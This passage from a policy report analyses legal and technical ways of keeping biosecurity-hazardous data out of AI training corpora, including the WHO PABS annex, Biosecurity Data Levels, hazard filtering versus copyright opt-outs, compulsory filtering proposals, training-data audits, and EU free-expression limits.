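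The same terms have some security value, since the database's operators can identify users and close their accounts. They come close to the managed access proposed for BDL-1. But a registered user who wants to train a model for a lawful purpose would generally pass an identity check, and the terms don't sort sequences by hazard. Laboratories can also deposit the same sequence in GenBank, where nobody has to register. A database that tightened its terms while others stayed open might lose contributors and users to them.

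GISAID mainly holds sequences, so its terms do little to restrict the functional data in the higher Biosecurity Data Levels. Researchers often publish that data with their papers. A journal could require them to put it in a secure environment instead, but they could submit to another journal.

### The WHO annex

WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement in 2025 but left an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing for later. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens with pandemic potential in return for fairer access to vaccines, tests and treatments. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that negotiators missed their first deadline and that the World Health Assembly gave them another year in May 2026. The annex was still unfinished after the November session. Member states said they aimed to complete it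 for the assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

In July, negotiators were considering two plans, one from a group of African countries and one from the EU. Both include a network of laboratories, recognised sequence databases and legally binding contracts, but they differ on where the data should be held and when a user must start sharing benefits. By September, negotiators were still discussing how to recognise databases and what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". The draft definition quoted in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) covers any pathogen that could spread continuously among humans and cause a pandemic emergency.

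This trigger is closer to a test of hazard than almost anything in European data law, but it leads to a duty to share. The annex would make data on the most dangerous pathogens available faster and to more people. Its contracts and recognised databases could still help with security by requiring users to identify themselves and keep records. Negotiators would have to add that purpose to already difficult talks, and countries that want open data access might see it as a way for rich states to keep control.

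Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, doubts that access terms would even secure the sharing of benefits, because users can often get the same pathogen elsewhere and tracking who used which sequence may be impractical. Love would instead impose the duty to share benefits when a company seeks approval to sell a vaccine, since governments have leverage at that point. Access terms meant to control hazard face the same problems, but Love's remedy doesn't work for them because someone who misuses a biological model never asks a regulator for approval. Controls on hazard therefore have to work earlier, before the data is widely available.

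No government or funder appears to have adopted the Biosecurity Data Levels.

### Document D

Document D already exists, so the levels wouldn't apply to it. If a laboratory repeated the measurements after a law took effect, the new table would need a classification. A table of how well different virus variants spread between people would fall into BDL-3, or BDL-4 if some variants were worse than known natural strains and the virus family could cause a pandemic. The same measurements on a bacterium would fall into BDL-0.

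If the table were in BDL-4, the laboratory would keep it in a secure environment. A vaccine researcher could apply to analyse it there and take away checked results. The developer of a general chatbot couldn't copy it into its training corpus. The developer of a small biological model might get permission to train there but would have to keep the model's parameters in that environment.

Unlike the Data Governance Act, the Biosecurity Data Levels would require the laboratory to impose these conditions because of what a model could learn from the table, even if it contained no confidential information. Recall and the false-positive rate would therefore depend on how well the Board defined its categories. For functional data on viruses, recall could be high and the false-positive rate low.

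The protection would end if the table leaked. A watermark might help identify the source, but the proposal mainly covers the people who create, hold and request data, and it doesn't specify what a developer must do with a leaked copy. The restrictions would also end if the virus caused a significant outbreak.

The proposal would do almost nothing about the other three documents. The pirated textbook and the hobbyist's post contain no virus data, and the virology article is already public. If a similar article appeared after the law took effect, the researchers might have to put their measurements in a secure environment, but they could still describe their conclusions in the text. A language model could learn those conclusions, but the measurements would not be available to train a biological model.

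## Legal exclusion and hazard filtering compared on one corpus

This report has so far applied every law and experiment to the same four documents, so one table can show their effects. The row for text filtering uses the strong filter from *Deep Ignorance*, and the row for source control uses the Biosecurity Data Levels. The ban on child abuse images has no row because none of the four documents contains such images.

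| | A: open-access virology article | B: pirated textbook chapter | C: hobbyist's post on dangerous chemicals | D: unpublished table on pathogen variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Governance Act | Stays: outside the Act | Stays: outside the Act | Stays: a forum isn't a data broker | Laboratory may withhold it, to protect confidential information |
| GDPR | Stays: naming authors is no bar | Stays | Name may have to go; chemistry stays | No effect: no personal data |
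| Copyright | Stays: free licence | Removed, unless the publisher sells a licence | Depends on the forum's robots.txt file | Little effect: mostly facts |
| AI Act | Developer's choice | Removed under the developer's copyright policy | Developer's choice | Developer's choice |
| China's 2025 standard | Stays: virology isn't a listed risk | Removed: infringes copyright | Name may need consent; chemistry may count as illegal content | No effect if the supplier vouches for it |
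| EU terrorist content rules | Stays: research | Stays: education | Stays, unless the purpose is terrorist | No effect: not public |
| EU export controls | Stays: public | Stays: on sale | Stays: public | May need a licence to leave the EU |
| Text filtering | Removed: virology terms | Probably removed: one passage is enough | Stays: the filter covers only biology | Uncertain: mostly numbers |
| Source control | Stays: already public | Stays: already public | Stays: not about viruses | Restricted, if produced after the rules begin |

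The laws clearly remove only B, always because of copyright. C is the only document with explicit instructions, yet nothing in the table reliably removes its chemistry. A second filter for chemical weapons text, like the one Anthropic tested, would probably remove it. A developer with both filters would probably exclude A, B and C, and copyright would then exclude nothing more.

D is different, because only a rule that binds the laboratory restricts it dependably.

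### A million documents

Comparing how much harmless text each approach removes requires a corpus larger than four documents. Suppose a corpus has a million documents, 1,000 of them hazardous. Suppose also that copyright opt-outs remove 40% of the hazardous documents and 10% of the rest, while a hazard filter removes 95% of the hazardous documents and 5% of the rest.

These numbers are invented, and 40% is a high assumption for copyright. Opt-outs removed only 8% of the tokens in the corpus that Fan and colleagues studied, and nobody has measured what share of hazardous text they remove. The filter's 95% is slightly below the recall that O'Brien and colleagues measured on their test documents.

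If the two methods work independently, a hazardous document gets past both with probability 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, so together they remove 97%.

| | Hazardous documents removed | Harmless documents removed | Chance that a fact stated in five documents survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-outs | 400 | 99,900 | 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99% |
| Hazard filter | 950 | 49,950 | 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23% |
| Both | 970 | 144,855 | 1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 14% |

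The last column treats the removal of each of the five documents as independent. Opt-outs then remove all five with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so at least one copy almost always remains.

Adding opt-outs to the filter removes 20 more hazardous documents and 94,905 more harmless ones, or about 4,700 harmless documents for each hazardous one. A developer may owe it to publishers to honour opt-outs, but honouring them would be a very inefficient way to improve security.

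The filter also does much worse on facts that many pages repeat. With 20 copies, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%, and with 100 copies it is 99%. Filtering therefore suits knowledge that only a few documents contain.

### When removals are correlated

In practice, removals are correlated. Several copies of a paper may be on one publisher's site, and a classifier that misses a paragraph will usually miss an exact copy of it. In the extreme case, all five documents are kept or removed together, and the chance that the fact survives falls to 60% under opt-outs, 5% under the filter and 3% under both.

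That is less reassuring than it looks, because correlation doesn't change the average number of surviving copies, which under the filter is 0.25 per fact (5 × 0.05). When a fact does survive, independent misses usually leave one copy of it, whereas fully correlated misses leave all five.

Five copies are worse than one, because models remember repeated facts better. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the frequency of a fact strongly predicts whether a model recalls it. But in *LMEnt* (2025), models learned even some facts that appeared only one to ten times in a stretch of training.

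The classifier is most likely to miss every copy of a fact that appears mainly in a language or format it handles badly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the web's many languages, cost, errors and cultural bias among the reasons filtering is "deceptively difficult".

The two methods' removals can also be correlated. If opt-outs happened to cover all 50 hazardous documents that the filter missed, the combination would remove everything. If they covered only documents that the filter catches anyway, they would add nothing, and the fact would still survive 23% of the time. The second case is probably closer to the truth. Large medical and news publishers are prominent among the sites that opt out, and their clear English prose should be easy for a classifier to recognise. A rough translation on a personal site is likely to escape both methods.

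Fan and colleagues came close to testing whether knowledge survives the removal of its sources, though they used news instead of hazardous knowledge. They compiled 1,000 multiple-choice questions about facts in *New York Times* articles. A model trained on all the text answered 28.9% correctly, one trained without opted-out sites 27.5%, and one trained without those sites or 1,158 news publishers 27.3%. The researchers interpret the drop as a loss of specific knowledge, but a gap of 14 to 16 questions could be chance. Even the model trained on all the text knew little, so the test had little room to show a loss.

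### Proposals for a legal duty

On these numbers a hazard filter is far better than opt-outs, but European law obliges developers to respect opt-outs and leaves hazard filtering to their judgement. In December 2024, Hausenloy and colleagues proposed making filtering compulsory, as one of five main measures along the data supply chain:

- **Canary tokens.** Producers of dangerous documents would insert a unique random string in each one and register it with a regulator. The regulator would tell developers in private which strings to look for, and developers would have to exclude any document that contained one.
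- **Mandatory filtering.** Developers would have to run automated filters before training. Government safety agencies would set the criteria, and auditors would check the results.
- **Mandatory reporting.** Above some threshold, developers and data vendors would disclose their datasets to a government auditor, with details of sources, composition and filtering.
- **Data security.** Developers and vendors would protect training data, and the programs that generate synthetic data, as carefully as they protect model parameters.
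- **Know your customer.** Vendors would verify who was buying large or sensitive datasets, much as banks verify their clients.

They would introduce these in three phases, starting with tokens to show how much unauthorised use there is. Reporting and customer checks would come next, and filtering and data security would follow only "if necessary". This keeps early costs low, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that a developer publishes before the last phase.

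Canary tokens would work for a narrow class of documents. The journal behind A could add a canary string to it, and exact copies on other sites would carry the string too. The laboratory could mark D in case it leaked. The hobbyist behind C has no reason to register anything, and a model that rephrases a marked page will probably drop the string.

Hausenloy and colleagues expect developers to accept filtering partly because it improves models. Removing spam does improve models today, but that may not last. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri and Duchi (2026) trained models with plentiful computing power and scarce data, and found that with enough compute, "the best data filter is no data filter." They studied filters for quality, so their result doesn't count against removing hazardous text. But it suggests that the largest developers will have less commercial reason to filter,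 which strengthens the case for a duty to do so.

The proposal also cites the AI Act's minimum standards for training data as a legal basis for compulsory filtering. Those standards apply only to high-risk AI systems, not to the pretraining of general-purpose models, so a European duty to filter out hazardous material would need new legislation.

No government appears to have passed such rules, but later work has developed parts of the idea separately. *Smart Data Portfolios* (2025) proposes a reporting scheme with a short public statement of the categories of data in use and a fuller filing for the regulator. The filing would give the weight of each category and an estimate of the overall risk of the mixture, with records of sources and checks. Officials could learn from it what the AI Act's public summary leaves out, although the scheme is closer to disclosure rules in credit reporting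 and data protection than to a control on hazardous material.

Other proposals focus on the finished model. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* objects that developers have so much discretion over their biological risk assessments that the AI Office can't easily compare them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill for the United States published on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys a system. Harvard's Belfer Center proposes that licensed private auditors enforce biosecurity safeguards, with the government defining the outcomes. A developer could meet an outcome standard by filtering or by other means.

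There is a good argument for regulating outcomes, since filtering is only a means to them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences for open-weight models, but advises against relying on it alone. It also notes that researchers don't yet know which training content leads to which capabilities. A statute that fixed the filtering method could be out of date within a year. A duty to filter to a measured standard, which a regulator could revise, would mostly avoid this problem but would still face four others.

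### Defining hazard without publishing a guide to it

A company that risks a fine needs to know what it must remove. But the more precisely a regulator describes that material, the more the description helps someone who is looking for it.

A broad definition is much less useful for finding hazardous documents than a narrow one. The filter in the example flags 50,900 documents, of which 950, or about one in 54, are hazardous. If a more precise filter had the same recall but flagged only 0.01% of harmless documents, or about 100, nine in ten of the documents it flagged would be hazardous. Anyone who obtained that filter could use it to find hazardous documents in a public web archive.

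A regulator could therefore publish broad criteria, such as families of viruses and types of technique, and keep its test documents secret. Public export-control lists already name dangerous pathogens without explaining how to misuse them. If a developer contested a fine, it could see the secret documents under court rules for confidential evidence. However, broad criteria would also exclude harmless material on medicine and biology.

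This trade-off also affects a newer idea, filters that developers could share to keep weapons-related content out of training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes such filters among its priorities. Sharing would help small companies that can't build their own, but every recipient could leak the filter. A broad word list could circulate fairly freely, but a precise classifier should run on servers that a trusted body controls.

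Filtering also creates a security risk, because a developer that runs a good classifier ends up with the most hazardous part of the web in one folder. The developer may need to keep that folder for audits or further research, so a duty to filter makes sense only together with the data security that Hausenloy and colleagues leave until the same final phase.

### Checking a secret corpus

Companies treat their corpora as trade secrets, and no inspector could read trillions of words. A dishonest developer could show the inspector a clean corpus and train on another. The inspector therefore has to establish both what the corpus contains and that the developer trained the model on it.

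Cryptographers have a partial answer in zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about data without revealing the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit. The developer first commits to a dataset and a set of model parameters, in a form it can't later change, and proves that training on that dataset produced those parameters. An auditor can then ask for the result of any calculation on the hidden data. In principle, the auditor could ask how many documents a hazard classifier would still remove.

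Such proofs are far too slow for frontier models. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites a method that takes up to a second per training step for a model with ten million parameters, and Kimi K3 has 280,000 times as many.

Liu and Sharma's own method adds much less overhead. At each training step, software records a fingerprint of the model's parameters and another of the training text, and links the records so that later changes to them can be detected. It also repeats a random selection of steps to check that the recorded text produces the recorded change in the model. With a model of two billion parameters, this made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. The method's security depends partly on software that the developer runs but that the researchers assume the developer can't forge.

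A verifier can use these records to check whether a given text was in the training data. Confirming that the developer left a text out requires access to the data itself, which a company would grant only to a regulator or an auditor bound to secrecy. The check also relies on matching fragments of text, so it could detect a text but not a paraphrase of it.

Auditors could measure the filter more directly by planting documents. If an auditor adds 200 hazardous pages to the raw data before filtering and 10 get through, recall is about 95%, give or take three points, and the auditor can remove the 10 before training starts. The pages would have to be real ones that the developer hadn't seen, because Anthropic's experiment showed that a classifier can do very well on artificial test documents and badly on the web. Planting pages measures only recall, so the auditor would also need a random sample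 of what the filter removed to estimate how much of it was harmless.

With a cooperative developer, then, an audit looks feasible now. Proof against a determined cheat is still a research problem at frontier scale.

### Developers outside the jurisdiction

If nine developers filter their training data and a tenth releases the weights of an equally capable unfiltered model, an attacker will download the unfiltered one. The protection from filtering is therefore limited by the least filtered open-weight model, and a European law has little power over a company that never offers its model in Europe.

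The United States is unlikely to fill the gap soon. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that Congress has passed no broad law regulating AI. The White House's July policy on dangerous pathogen research doesn't prohibit purely computational work, including model development, unless it involves an entity of concern, such as certain foreign countries.

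The best reply is that a company can easily switch on a refusal or an output filter for European users alone, but pretraining a second frontier model for Europe would cost far too much. A company that wanted European customers would therefore probably filter the corpus for everyone. It could instead decide to stay out of the European market. Meta's licence for Llama 4 already withholds the model from companies based in the EU.

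Governments would have to cover the rest by agreement. Goldsmith, a specialist in AI corporate governance at the University of Technology Sydney, argues that the United States and China both have an interest in cooperating on biological risks from open models, because the global harm could match or exceed that of a nuclear war. China already tells developers in its governance framework not to train on sensitive weapons data, and Moonshot voluntarily removed security data from Kimi K3.1 Pro. Neither step is a commitment that another country could verify, but both make an agreement more plausible.

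Source control has an advantage here because it binds the laboratory. If a European law keeps D in a secure environment, a developer in any country has to go through that environment to use it. But a laboratory elsewhere could repeat the measurements and publish them. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their scheme can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules.

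### Freedom of expression and of science

Article 11 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information, and Article 13 requires scientific research to be free of constraint. Under Article 52, a law may limit these rights only if it respects their essence and the limit is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Preventing mass casualties is plainly such an aim, so the outcome of a challenge would depend on proportionality.

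The most relevant precedent is a copyright case in which Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul a rule that in practice makes large platforms screen users' uploads. In 2022 the Court upheld the rule, but held that a filter that couldn't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression. The hazard filter in the example would almost certainly fail that test if it were used on uploads, because it removes more than 50 harmless documents for each hazardous one, and even most of the hazardous ones are lawful to publish.

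However, removing a document such as the virology article from a corpus leaves it online for anyone to read, and its authors can still publish. Authors have no obvious right to have a company's model learn from their work. Chatbot users have a stronger complaint, because a filtered model may answer innocent medical questions less well. A filtered model with a search tool can still read the article, which is the main weakness of filtering but helps these users.

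A court would also ask whether the duty achieves its aim and whether a milder measure would be enough. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen conversations instead, so a filtering duty is easier to justify for open-weight models. But the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that although filtering the training data of protein models is effective and selective, further training may undo it. If unfiltered foreign models were also freely available, a developer could argue that the duty restricted research without protecting anyone.

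A reporting duty is less intrusive, though companies have challenged even that. xAI sued over a California law that makes developers publish information about their training data, arguing that it violates the First Amendment. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, which litigates for free speech, is supporting California on appeal, arguing that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws requiring accurate information about commercial products. A confidential report to a European regulator would raise fewer questions about speech and more about trade secrets.

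Source control conflicts most with Article 13 because it can stop scientists from publishing their own measurements. Bloomfield and colleagues advise governments to be wary of such barriers because free expression is important. They propose narrow and objective categories, guaranteed deadlines, and an appeal to a neutral body, which are the safeguards a European court would look for. These safeguards make a restriction on BDL-4 data fairly easy to defend, but restricting the ordinary viral sequences in BDL-1 would be much harder to justify.
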